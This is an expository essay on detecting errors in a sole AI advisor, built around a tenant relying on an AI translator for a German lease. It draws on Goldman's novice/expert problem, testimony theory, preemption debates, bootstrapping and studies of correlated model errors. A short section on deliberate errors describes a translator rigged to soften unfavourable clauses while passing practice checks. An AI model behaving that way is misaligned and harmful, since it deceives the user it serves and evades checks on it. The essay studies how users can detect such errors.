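# Detecting errors in an AI advisor when there is no other source

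## What a sole advisor is, and what detecting an error requires

A sole advisor is the only source a person can consult on a subject, so they have nothing independent to check it against. Suppose someone who reads no German has to sign a German lease tomorrow, and their only help is an AI translator. It translates clause 14 as a right to leave with thirty days' notice. If the German requires ninety, the mistranslation can read as smoothly as a correct translation would. The tenant can ask the translator whether it is sure, have it translate the clause again, or ask for a word-by-word explanation, but every answer comes from the same translator.

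Philosophers have studied the general problem with human experts. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He listed five kinds of evidence for that choice, but several require a second expert, which the tenant doesn't have.

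More people are ending up in a position like the tenant's. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and outside work the largest category of use is "asking", meaning seeking information or clarification. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of conversations, and that practical guidance made up about another 29%.

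Health is a large part of this. In the past year, 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information, according to *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by KFF, an American health-policy organisation. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments* (2026), 28% of adults gave speed as a reason, and between 20% and 25% wanted to work out symptoms or understand lab results, treatments or a doctor's diagnosis. Like a lease in German, a lab report may be hard for the person who receives it to interpret alone. About 42% of those who took physical-health advice from AI never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*.

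The lease example is also plausible. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) describes how machine translation with no human revision is spreading into high-stakes settings. It cites a 2024 survey in which Polish legal practitioners placed a lot of trust in generic machine translation and showed little awareness of its risks.

### Having no second source

Sometimes an AI system is the only source of information. For example, it may have processed a hundred thousand pages of records that no human has read through.

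More often other sources exist, but the user cannot reach or understand them. Perhaps no sworn translator can do the job by tomorrow at a price the tenant can pay. German tenancy law is online, but it is in German, which the tenant cannot read. KFF found that 19% of people who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider.

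An apparent second source can also be the same advisor again. The tenant sends the lease to a friend, who pastes clause 14 into the same app and writes back "thirty days". Another translation website also gives thirty days, because it runs on the same model under a different name. The tenant now counts three sources for thirty days, although all three answers come from one model.

### The guru and the followers

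Goldman's example of this is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Write H for some claim and X(H) for "X believes H". A layperson who learns that X believes H should multiply their odds on H by a likelihood ratio, the chance that X would believe H if it were true divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false:

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)

Now a second person, Y, agrees. The ratio for the two opinions together is

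[P(X(H) | H) × P(Y(H) | X(H), H)] / [P(X(H) | not-H) × P(Y(H) | X(H), not-H)]

If Y is a blind follower, Y is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false. Both of Y's terms equal 1, and the expression reduces to the ratio for X alone. Y's agreement therefore adds no evidence, and adding more blind followers wouldn't change that. Y's terms also cancel if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

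Y's agreement with the advisor X counts as evidence for H only if P(Y(H) | X(H), H) is larger than P(Y(H) | X(H), not-H). An independent source is one that is more likely to agree with the advisor when the advisor is right than when it is wrong. Y can meet this condition by judging H without relying on X, as a second eyewitness would, or by listening to X's reasons and agreeing only after looking for flaws that X never considered.

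Suppose the tenant in the lease example starts at even odds on thirty days, and the translator is nine times as likely to output "thirty" when that is correct as when it is not. If it outputs "thirty", the tenant should be 90% sure. Agreement from a friend who agrees with the translator 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, leaves the tenant at 90%. If the friend knows some German from school, and would agree 90% of the time when the translator is right and 30% when it is wrong, their agreement raises this to about 96%.

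A user who doesn't know how their sources work has to decide whether to treat them as independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, one may assume that experts' opinions are independent of one another given the truth, and so go by how many experts hold each view. Goldman rejected this as a default because people in the same field so often take their views from the same third parties.

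For AI models, the measurements support Goldman's view. On the multiple-choice questions in HELM, a collection of benchmarks, two models that both answer wrongly pick the same wrong option about 60% of the time, according to the summary in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). If their errors were random, they would match a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options. The original analysis, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found more overlap between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so progress in AI may not supply better second opinions.

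Models' errors overlapped even more on questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

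Low correlation is not enough by itself, though. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calculates how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept 0.5% of them. If their errors overlap as much as possible, both accept 5%, even though each model is as accurate as before. Real pairs fall in between. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. A translator from another company is therefore a partial second source that will expose some of the first one's mistakes, but its agreement deserves less weight than a fully independent source's would.

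### A second session of the same model

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model in a new chat. The new chat doesn't include the earlier conversation, and it may produce a different answer because models choose their words partly at random. But the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, are the same, so any gap or misreading that training left in them is present in both chats.

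Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical images in *Verification Mirage*. Six small open models answered questions about the images, and each then judged in a fresh context whether its own answer was correct. They accepted 71% of the wrong answers. General leniency doesn't fully explain this, because the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced it, even though the prompt hid the answer's source. The models also solved the questions again without seeing their first answers. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time.

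Even if the fresh sessions had accepted every correct answer, Goldman's ratio would be only 1/0.71, so acceptance would be about 1.4 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. Acceptance would then raise a user's confidence in an answer from 90% to about 93%. Larger models working on text may well do better. Judging an answer about a scan often means reading the whole scan again, whereas one can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in.

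A fresh session also helps more when the task is to search a long document for defects. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. When two fresh sessions of one model reviewed them, both sessions found only about 52% of the errors that either found, so the second caught some that the first had missed. Two such reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different, top-tier model raised that to 56.7%. The same-model figures need some caution because Song discarded one run of doubtful origin and has no raw model output for the rest.

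### When a check is informative

The same reasoning covers any check, whether it is a repeated question, a stated confidence of 95% or a citation that turns out to exist. A check is informative only if

P(result | answer wrong) ≠ P(result | answer right)

and the further apart the two probabilities are, the more the result should move the user. Suppose the tenant asks "Are you sure?" and the translator replies "yes" for 95% of its correct translations and 95% of its incorrect ones. The reply is worthless, however reassuring it sounds. If it replies "yes" for 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones, then a "no" is eight times as likely after an error and well worth acting on. A "yes" still shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.6.

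The user also needs a reason to believe that the two probabilities differ. Goldman's novice may revise further on hearing Y only if they are justified in thinking that Y discriminates. Likewise, even if a check separated right translations from wrong ones almost perfectly, the tenant would have no grounds for relying on it if they had no way of knowing that it did.

Detecting that one answer is wrong is different from estimating how often the source is wrong. If the tenant knew that the translator gets 95% of clauses right, they could expect about two bad clauses in forty. That might be enough to decide whether to sign, but not to tell whether clause 14 is wrong. Conversely, if clauses 14 and 30 contradict each other in English and the tenant knows that the German is consistent, at least one of the translations is wrong, but the tenant still doesn't know how many other mistakes there are.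 In the Colombian law test, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Nobody could tell from that which model to believe on a given question, and the majority vote still got nearly 16% of them wrong.

### Unstable, systematic and deliberate errors

Which checks have a chance depends on where the error comes from. An unstable error comes and goes: the translator gives thirty days tonight and ninety tomorrow. A systematic error comes back. In legal German *grundsätzlich* means "as a rule, with exceptions", while in everyday speech it often means "on principle, always". A translator that has only picked up the everyday sense will get such clauses wrong every time. (A wrong answer that returns with the same meaning at each asking is a self-consistent error.)

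Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of each there is in numerical guesses. They put 529 questions that allow only a rough estimate to 15 open models, most of them small, and collected about 350 answers per model to each question. They then split the error of each answer, on a logarithmic scale, into three parts:

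error = the model's overall bias + its further average error on this question + a remainder peculiar to this answer

When the user asks the same question again, only the remainder of the error changes. Leaving the constant bias aside, the question-level part accounted for about 91% of the error variance in the typical model. If answers share a fraction ρ of their error variance, N of them are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers, which for thirty answers from one model came to about 1.1. The remainders were uncorrelated across answers, so the answers were independent draws in a narrow statistical sense, but they were close to useless as second opinions because they all carried the same question-level error.

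In a deliberate error, the system could have produced the right answer but gives a wrong one to serve another goal. For example, the letting agency might have supplied the translator and instructed it to soften any clause that could put a tenant off. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, mention intentional misuse and faults in training as ways a system can come to pursue goals other than the user's, but in their own experiments they prompted a model to argue for false answers. Deliberate errors can be as stable as systematic ones, with the added difficulty that the system may react to the check itself. For example, the agency's translator could translate every practice sentence correctly and still soften clause 14.

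### Expert-only and open statements

Every check has to end in something the user can judge without the advisor's help. Goldman calls statements "esoteric" if a novice cannot assess their truth and "exoteric" if a novice can. Plainer names are "expert-only" and "open". A statement can be expert-only because the novice doesn't understand it, like the German text of clause 14, or because the novice understands it but can't tell whether it is true, like the English sentence "clause 14 requires ninety days' notice".

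The tenant can still check some things about the lease. They can count the clauses and see whether a figure in the German is missing from the English. They can also tell whether the English reads well, and people seem to rely on this heavily. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites evidence that errors in fluency affect people's trust in a translation more than errors in meaning do. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy when a translator can write excellent English and still get a number wrong.

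Whether a statement is open depends on who is asking and when. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. For ordinary people in 2000 the claim was expert-only, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. If an astronomer keeps getting such claims right in advance, a novice can check that track record without learning any astronomy. The statement about Clause 14 also becomes open when the tenant gives notice and the landlord either accepts thirty days or asks for another two months' rent.

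## What justifies believing a source that cannot be checked

The tenant has to sign tomorrow, long before they give notice and find out what clause 14 requires. Until then, the only reason to believe it requires thirty days is that the translator said so. Philosophers call learning from someone's word "testimony", and they disagree about whether someone's word alone can justify a belief.

### Four views of testimony

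The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that the facts usually match their reports, much as we take smoke for a sign of fire after often seeing the two together. Philosophers who side with Hume are called reductionists. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) defines reductionists as those who require positive grounds for accepting testimony, such as evidence that the speaker is reliable.

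On the reductionist view, a tenant is justified in believing the translator only as far as their own experience supports doing so. They may have tried it on Spanish, which they speak, or used it to order dinner in Berlin and got the dish they expected. That is some evidence, but only weak evidence that it correctly translates notice periods in German tenancy law. A tenant without any such experience should suspend judgment.

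Goldman isn't convinced by the usual objection that nobody has personally checked enough testimony to conclude that people are generally reliable. A small child who hears "cat" while looking at a cat can see that the speaker is looking at it too, so the child may collect plenty of evidence that people talk about things they are in a position to know. A chatbot's user can't collect evidence this way, because they can't see what an answer draws on.

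Tyler Burge and Richard Foley treat trust as the default. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, a person may accept anything they understand that is presented as true, without evidence about the speaker, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Foley likewise thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us when we know nothing about their reliability.

Read literally, Burge's principle lets the tenant accept the answer of thirty days straight away. Foley's version is harder to extend to a machine because, as Goldman points out, it rests our trust in others partly on their similarity to us. I trust my own faculties, so I have reason to trust yours, which are much like mine. A language model acquired its abilities very differently, so the tenant can't assume that it is reliable wherever a person would be.

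Default trust is also easy to lose. Goldman gives an example in which you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some justification for believing the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a tenant who discovers that page three of the lease never uploaded should stop trusting the translator's summary of that page.

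Elizabeth Fricker asks more of the hearer than Burge does. The hearer need not show that testimony in general is reliable, but they must monitor the particular speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. People give many such signs, including hesitation, evasive answers and a lack of training. An AI translator gives fewer useful ones. Levy says that anyone can tell when ChatGPT has broken down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. Monitoring will catch that kind of failure, but not a wrong number in a good English sentence. A tenant may therefore be unable to meet Fricker's demand.

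John Hardwig thinks a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily "blind", because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons, but can still produce knowledge. If the translator is reliable, the tenant may know that the notice period is thirty days without being able to explain why the translator deserves trust. The difficulty, according to Levy, is that people who trust the right expert in this way are lucky. A tenant with a wrong translation has the same grounds for confidence, as far as either tenant can tell, so Hardwig's view does not help find the error.

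### Testimony or an instrument reading

These theories were all built for human speakers and may not apply to machines at all. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the common view that only people can testify. On this view, a testifier must intend to convey something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone we can trust in the full sense, meaning they could betray us and not merely break down. Fricker, for example, calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", though she accepts that a passenger who finds out they are automated may still have good grounds for believing them.

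An AI's output differs from a thermometer reading because the user has to interpret the reading, but simply believes or doubts the sentences a chatbot produces. Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". The output must state or imply a proposition, an AI must have generated it with no other human directly involved, and it must seem to the user much like a person's testimony. A phone that reads out a text message from your brother doesn't qualify, because the testimony is your brother's. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction doesn't qualify either.

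None of these conditions concerns how often the system is right. A translator that mistranslates every third clause would meet them, so calling its output AI-testimony doesn't yet give the tenant a reason to believe it.

Later work disagrees. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes a view on which intentions may not matter, because a sentence could pass on knowledge as long as a state that carries the information reliably causes it. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reply in effect that this view leaves out accountability. They argue that asserting something is an act, and that only a moral agent can answer for it. If we cannot hold a machine responsible for what it does, we cannot hold it accountable for how good its outputs are as reasons for belief. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests a compromise in which philosophers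 treat AI as if it were a human testifier when that helps them reason about it, but use the human vocabulary only within that as-if model.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes a more testable proposal. A model trained on text inherits what human testimony has produced, but it does not have the standing of a testifier. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than details such as who said something, where it came from and what counted against it. If that is right, the translator could reproduce the standard wording of a notice clause very well but have lost the objection a lawyer once raised to the usual reading.

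The dispute matters to the tenant mainly because of sincerity and accountability. A human translator can be mistaken or can lie. According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, a 2012 book by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, we have some reason to presume that other people are sincere, because we naturally speak the truth ourselves and they are basically like us. That argument doesn't apply to a machine. Treating the output as an instrument reading doesn't remove the problem either, because a thermometer can't lie but someone can rig it. The tenant has as much to fear from a translator that the letting agency has tampered with as from a dishonest human, so they need to know whose interests the system serves in either case.

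Accountability affects how much care the tenant can expect. A professional translator who gets clause 14 wrong may lose clients or face a claim for damages, so they have a reason to check their work. Freiman would hold the people and institutions behind an AI responsible for its output, but admits that it is hard to say which of them should be. That difficulty matters a lot for compensation but less for whether to believe the answer, which still depends on the likelihood ratio.

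### Goldman's five kinds of evidence with one source

Goldman argues, against Hardwig, that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. He lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts", the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Fewer of these are available when there is only one expert.

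Arguments can help a novice directly if the novice can judge the premises and see that the conclusion follows. This is possible with one source, but only where the premises are open statements. Arguments can also help indirectly, when the novice watches two experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more, even without following the details. The tenant has no such debate to watch. They could ask the translator to argue for thirty days and then for ninety, but the same system would write both arguments, and the better one might only show which side is easier to argue. Levy doubts this evidence even when the debaters are human, because a well-prepared debater can outshine a genuine expert.

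Agreement from other experts disappears by definition.

Appraisal by meta-experts is still partly available. For people, it includes degrees and professional licences, which Goldman treats as a form of agreement because the certifiers are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a published evaluation. A tenant with no second source on German leases may still have evidence about the AI translator, such as a university's test of it on legal German. If the test resembles their lease, the tenant can use the score to estimate how often to expect errors, but not to determine whether clause 14 contains one.

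Evidence about a source's interests is also still usable when there is only one source. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice who has two experts can use such a difference to favour the one without the conflict, while a novice who has one can only lower their trust, though they may also learn which way to expect errors to lean. If the agency would rather the tenant saw thirty days and its own translator gives ninety, that answer deserves more belief than thirty would.

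Goldman thinks track records, such as an astronomer's record of predicting eclipses, may be the best evidence of all, and they don't require a second expert. Levy warns that if your new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that you needed new ones. Similarly, a tenant who follows a translated form and gets a parking permit has evidence that the translation was good enough for that purpose, but less evidence about the small print they never had to use.

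### Levy's sceptical argument

Levy accepts that people use all five kinds of evidence and are right to. But he argues in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis* that the list can't give novices what Goldman wanted, a basis for trust that separates those who trust well from those who trust badly.

Levy argues that a novice can't properly apply any item on the list without making further judgments that themselves take expertise. They must decide whether the experts who agree are independent enough, whether a source of funding corrupts, or whether past successes are relevant. When a real expert rules on a question outside their own field, philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" and treat the verdict as unreliable. A novice is no better placed to rule on such matters, so knowing that they reached a verdict this way is a reason to doubt it. Levy concludes that in practice people extend trust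 they already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts the professor it employs, just as someone who trusts a dishonest institute trusts its professor, and the second person may check credentials as carefully as the first.

This describes much of the trust people place in AI. The tenant probably relies on the translator because they trust the company behind it, a newspaper that praised it, or a friend who uses it. If that original trust was misplaced, checking the company's credentials with the same newspaper won't correct the mistake.

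But Levy's hardest cases are long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which one side works to look like experts and to confuse the record. He grants that a novice can sometimes read the record easily, but replies that disputes with such clear records don't last, because if the evidence were useful, we would already have used it. That reply is weaker for a translator released last month, because nobody may have tested it on the kind of document the tenant has. The tenant may also be able to mark some of its answers without trusting anyone's interpretation of the record. Levy's argument therefore applies most strongly to borrowed evidence, such as ratings and reputations, and much less to answers that users can mark for themselves.

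### Whether the user's own reasons still count

Suppose the translator's answer looks wrong to the tenant, who has rented for twenty years and has never seen a notice period of thirty days. May the tenant rely on that experience instead?

On Zagzebski's account, as Baril explains it, someone is an authority for me if I carefully judge for myself that I will do better by believing them than by trying to work the matter out. The authority's belief then gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons for or against the claim rather than adding to them, which is called preemption. I have such a reason whatever the authority believes, so if it had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. Zagzebski allows that instruments such as thermometers and GPS systems can be authorities in this sense.

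Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* applies the idea to AI systems that have demonstrated their reliability and superiority. Under "AI Preemptionism", the outputs of these systems should replace the user's own reasons. Lange also argues that the classic objections, such as the danger of uncritical deference, apply more strongly to AI than to human authorities, partly because AI systems are opaque. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions.

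Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives the most careful argument for preemption. An expert reasons better than a layperson about the subject and has normally considered all the layperson's evidence. If the layperson weighs that evidence alongside the expert's verdict, they will move at least slightly away from the verdict. Since the verdict was probably the rational response to the evidence, that move is probably a mistake. For example, the layperson may have counted the same evidence twice.

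Grundmann compares this to seeing objects that look red on a factory line and then learning that a red lamp is shining on them. The objects still look red, but this is no longer evidence that they are red, and looking again or more closely won't help.

The argument holds only under three conditions:

- The layperson has no reason to think that they hold relevant evidence the expert lacks.
- They have no reason to think that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field.
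- They have no reason to think that the same evidence would support more than one rational answer.

With an AI advisor, the condition about evidence will often fail, because a chatbot has only its training and what the user has given it. If the landlord mentioned "three months" on the phone and the tenant never typed that in, the translator's answer did not account for it, so preemption gives the tenant no reason to ignore the landlord's remark.

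The user must also have good reason to regard the source as an expert. Grundmann concedes that when the evidence of expertise is weak, an expert's verdict only partly cancels the layperson's own reasons, and the verdict's outrageousness may then be enough reason to reject it. A tenant who downloaded the translator this morning has only weak evidence of its expertise. So preemption demands the most of users who have already established that their advisor is good.

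Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, objects that preemption discards good evidence even then. In one case, Fiona has a sore foot. Irene, a talented medical intern, examines the test results and diagnoses Condition A. Phyllis, an expert physician, examines them independently and agrees. Surely Fiona should be a little more confident than if she had only Phyllis's opinion. Yet if Phyllis's verdict replaces all Fiona's other evidence, Irene's opinion counts for nothing. In another version, Fiona is herself an apprentice in medicine and has studied the results, and her own opinion is discarded too.

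Suppose Fiona starts at even odds between two conditions, Phyllis is right 95% of the time and Fiona 80%, and their errors are independent. If they agree, Fiona should be almost 99% confident. If they disagree, she should still side with Phyllis, but with 83% confidence rather than 95%. Weighing the two opinions leads her to the same diagnosis as preemption would, but her lower confidence when they disagree gives her a reason to ask for another test.

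### The 4,000 pills and the 450-euro dinner

Lackey raises a different objection in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, which is that preemption leaves no way to reject an authority's claim when it is obviously false. Suppose a churchgoer regards their pastor as an authority on morals, and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything else the churchgoer knows on the subject, it seems rational for the churchgoer to believe the claim.

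Zagzebski anticipated something like this with the example of a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient presumably has more trust in their belief that they shouldn't take so many pills than in their judgment that the physician is a good guide, so they can stop treating the physician as an authority. Lackey answers that this is just weighing the evidence, because anyone who compares each claim with their background knowledge to decide whether the speaker still counts as an authority hasn't set that knowledge aside.

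Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. If the patient's medical reasons have no weight, they can't be used to reject the physician's authority either. He argues instead that an expert's verdict replaces only domain-specific reasons, here medical ones. The patient can still use logic, knowledge from other fields and "social" evidence about what other people believe. Most patients would have heard if doctors ever prescribed 4,000 pills an hour. Since they haven't, other doctors probably wouldn't prescribe this, and the patient can refuse the pills without making a medical judgment.

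Grundmann then imagines the patient in an isolated community with no news of medicine elsewhere. The fact that they have never heard of such a prescription is now no evidence against it, and he accepts that it could be rational for them to believe the physician. He suggests that with so much at stake they might need to ask more physicians before acting, which someone with a sole advisor can't do. A person can also be isolated in this sense without living anywhere remote. The tenant, for example, would recognise an absurd prescription from ordinary life but doesn't know what German leases usually contain.

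In the restaurant case, which Grundmann takes from the philosopher David Christensen, five friends split a bill of 242 euros, and Paul works out that each owes 450 instead of 48.40. Even if Paul is the best at mental arithmetic, the others can reject his answer because a part can't be larger than the whole. Grundmann counts this as a truth of set theory, and so as a reason from outside arithmetic. That seems strained, since comparing 450 with 242 is also arithmetic. He has a better explanation for a similar case, in which a calculator displays 2 + 2 = 5. The calculator may be superior to us at difficult sums but not at sums that anyone can do. By that reasoning, users may keep their own judgment wherever they are as reliable as the advisor, even within its subject.

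Either explanation gives a reason to reject 450 euros. But if Paul had said 53, his answer would have passed the part-and-whole test. Likewise, the tenant would notice that a notice period of thirty years is absurd, but thirty days would look normal even if it were wrong. Rejecting outrageous answers protects users from large, visible errors, but a fluent advisor can also make many small errors that are hard to notice.

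Some outrageous answers are also true. Grundmann's examples include Einstein's finding that there may be no absolute fact about whether two events are simultaneous, and the Monty Hall puzzle. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host opens another door, with no car behind it, and offers a switch to the remaining one. About 85% of people stay with their first choice because the odds look equal, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. A contestant who rejected an advisor's recommendation to switch would halve their chance of winning while feeling quite sure of their choice.

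### When overruling makes a user less accurate

The main argument for always deferring comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Lackey quotes at length. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do. Following it lowers my error rate to the authority's, while overruling it leaves me with my own higher rate, so I do best by never overruling it.

Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. If green flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green only 75% of the time. If their guesses are unrelated to the order of the flashes, they are right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

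Lackey replies that someone could follow the authority every time because its word outweighs their own reasons, even though those reasons still count. She also thinks that other policies would beat constant deference, such as following the authority except when one is certain that it is wrong. This exception helps only if people are certain often enough when the authority is wrong and seldom enough when it is right. Many Monty Hall contestants, for example, are certain but mistaken.

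For a yes-or-no question, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other, the condition is exact. Overruling the advisor whenever its answer looks absurd improves accuracy only if

P(looks absurd | wrong) / P(looks absurd | right) > P(right) / P(wrong)

An advisor that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 in its favour, so a wrong answer must be more than 19 times as likely to look absurd as a right one. For a 99% advisor the figure is 99. The following invented cases show how quickly the advantage can vanish:

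| Advisor's accuracy | Wrong answers that look absurd | Right answers that look absurd | Chance that an absurd-looking answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 1% | 61% |
| 95% | 30% | 5% | 24% |
| 99% | 30% | 1% | 23% |

The user should overrule the advisor only in the top row. The middle row covers a subject, such as modern physics, where the truth often sounds wrong to outsiders. In the bottom row, the user recognizes absurdity as well as in the top row, but the advisor is better, so more of the answers that sound wrong are true.

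Raz's argument assumes that the user has no other relevant information and so, in effect, that right and wrong answers look absurd equally often. The ratio on the left is then 1, and overruling any advisor that is right more than half the time does harm. The argument fails when the user can spot the advisor's mistakes much better than chance, as the diners can with Paul's 450 euros.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and a user who rejects one doesn't have to adopt another. They can put off deciding, or prepare for more than one possibility. If the tenant thinks there is a 24% chance that thirty days is wrong, they shouldn't conclude that the notice period is ninety days, but they might well ask the landlord to confirm the period in writing before signing.

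## Why the advisor cannot establish its own reliability

The calculations so far assumed that the advisor was 95% or 99% accurate. The tenant doesn't know how accurate the translator is, and they can't find out by collecting many of its answers, because they have no other source to check those answers against.

### Roxanne and her fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who tries this with her fuel gauge. The gauge happens to be reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence either way. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, reproduces Vogel's outline of her reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

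1. The tank is full. (She takes this from the gauge.)
2. The gauge reads "full". (She can see that.)
3. So the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full.
4. So the gauge was right this time.
5. She does the same on many other days, with whatever the gauge reads.
6. So the gauge is reliable.

Vogel aimed the case at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Step 1 meets this condition because the gauge is in fact reliable, and step 2 meets it because Roxanne's eyesight is reliable. The remaining steps use only logic and ordinary generalisation. Yet Roxanne ends up with a perfect track record for a gauge she has never compared with a dipstick. Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone concludes that a source is reliable by checking its reports against themselves.

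The tenant would be bootstrapping if they had the translator work through forty German clauses, assumed that each translation was correct, and then scored the translator forty out of forty. It is easy to do this unknowingly, by remembering months of smooth answers as a good record without having found out whether any of them was correct.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* shows that the problem can arise without step 6, the generalisation from a few cases. If Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong, step 4 lets her conclude after one reading that it is always right. Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013) adds that a gauge that gave one of five readings at random would have only about a one in ten million chance of matching the tank ten days in a row. If Roxanne really knew of ten matches, she would be right to trust the gauge.

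Barnett therefore blames step 1. Before Roxanne has evidence about the gauge, she should believe its readings only as strongly as she expects it to be right, which he calls its expected reliability. For example, suppose a source answers yes/no questions, and you think it equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing. Its expected reliability is

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

If you have no other evidence about the questions, you should be 75% confident in each answer. A hundred such answers give you no reason to change your view of the source, because 75% is what you would expect from an even mixture of the two possibilities.

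Even slight overconfidence in a source's reports distorts the assessment of its reliability when those reports are used to grade it. Barnett adapts a case in which Charles knows that his barometer is either 95% or 100% reliable and thinks the two equally likely. He should be 97.5% sure of each reading, but he rounds this up to certainty. After a hundred days he credits the barometer with a hundred correct readings. A 95% reliable barometer would be right every time only about 0.6% of the time, so he concludes that his is perfect. All of his evidence for this comes from rounding up 97.5%, which might be harmless when he is only deciding whether to take an umbrella.

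### Investigations that cannot fail

Titelbaum offers a different diagnosis, based on the old idea that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. He calls an investigation "no-lose" when three things are true of the person carrying it out:

- At the start, they have no justification for believing the claim.
- They know in advance that they won't end up with justification for believing that the claim is false.
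- They know in advance that if the claim is true, they will end up with justification for believing it.

Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification should not allow investigations that can support a hypothesis but never count against it, apart from odd cases such as ones involving memory loss. Roxanne's method would be an investigation of this kind if it worked and she knew that it did, because she will count whatever the gauge reads as a match.

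In his example, a King of England hears a rumour from an unreliable source that the visiting jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, which must be true if he is a ladies' man and invented but convincing if he isn't. Giacomo will be killed if he disobeys, and nobles who know the truth are nearby to expose any disobedience. He talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. This gives the King no more reason to believe the rumour, because he had arranged to hear such stories either way.

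The probability of hearing convincing stories is 1 whether the rumour is true or false, so hearing them is not an informative check. The tenant would be in the same position as the King if they told the translator to make the best possible case that its translation is accurate.

The investigator has to know about the guarantee. If you drill for oil and there is oil below, your drilling was always going to find it, but it was still a real test because you didn't know that when you started. Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and objected that some good methods can only give one result. For example, whatever process tells me that I am conscious can't tell me that I'm not, yet it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that I never go from lacking justification for believing that I am conscious to having it. Roxanne, by contrast, starts without justification for trusting her gauge.

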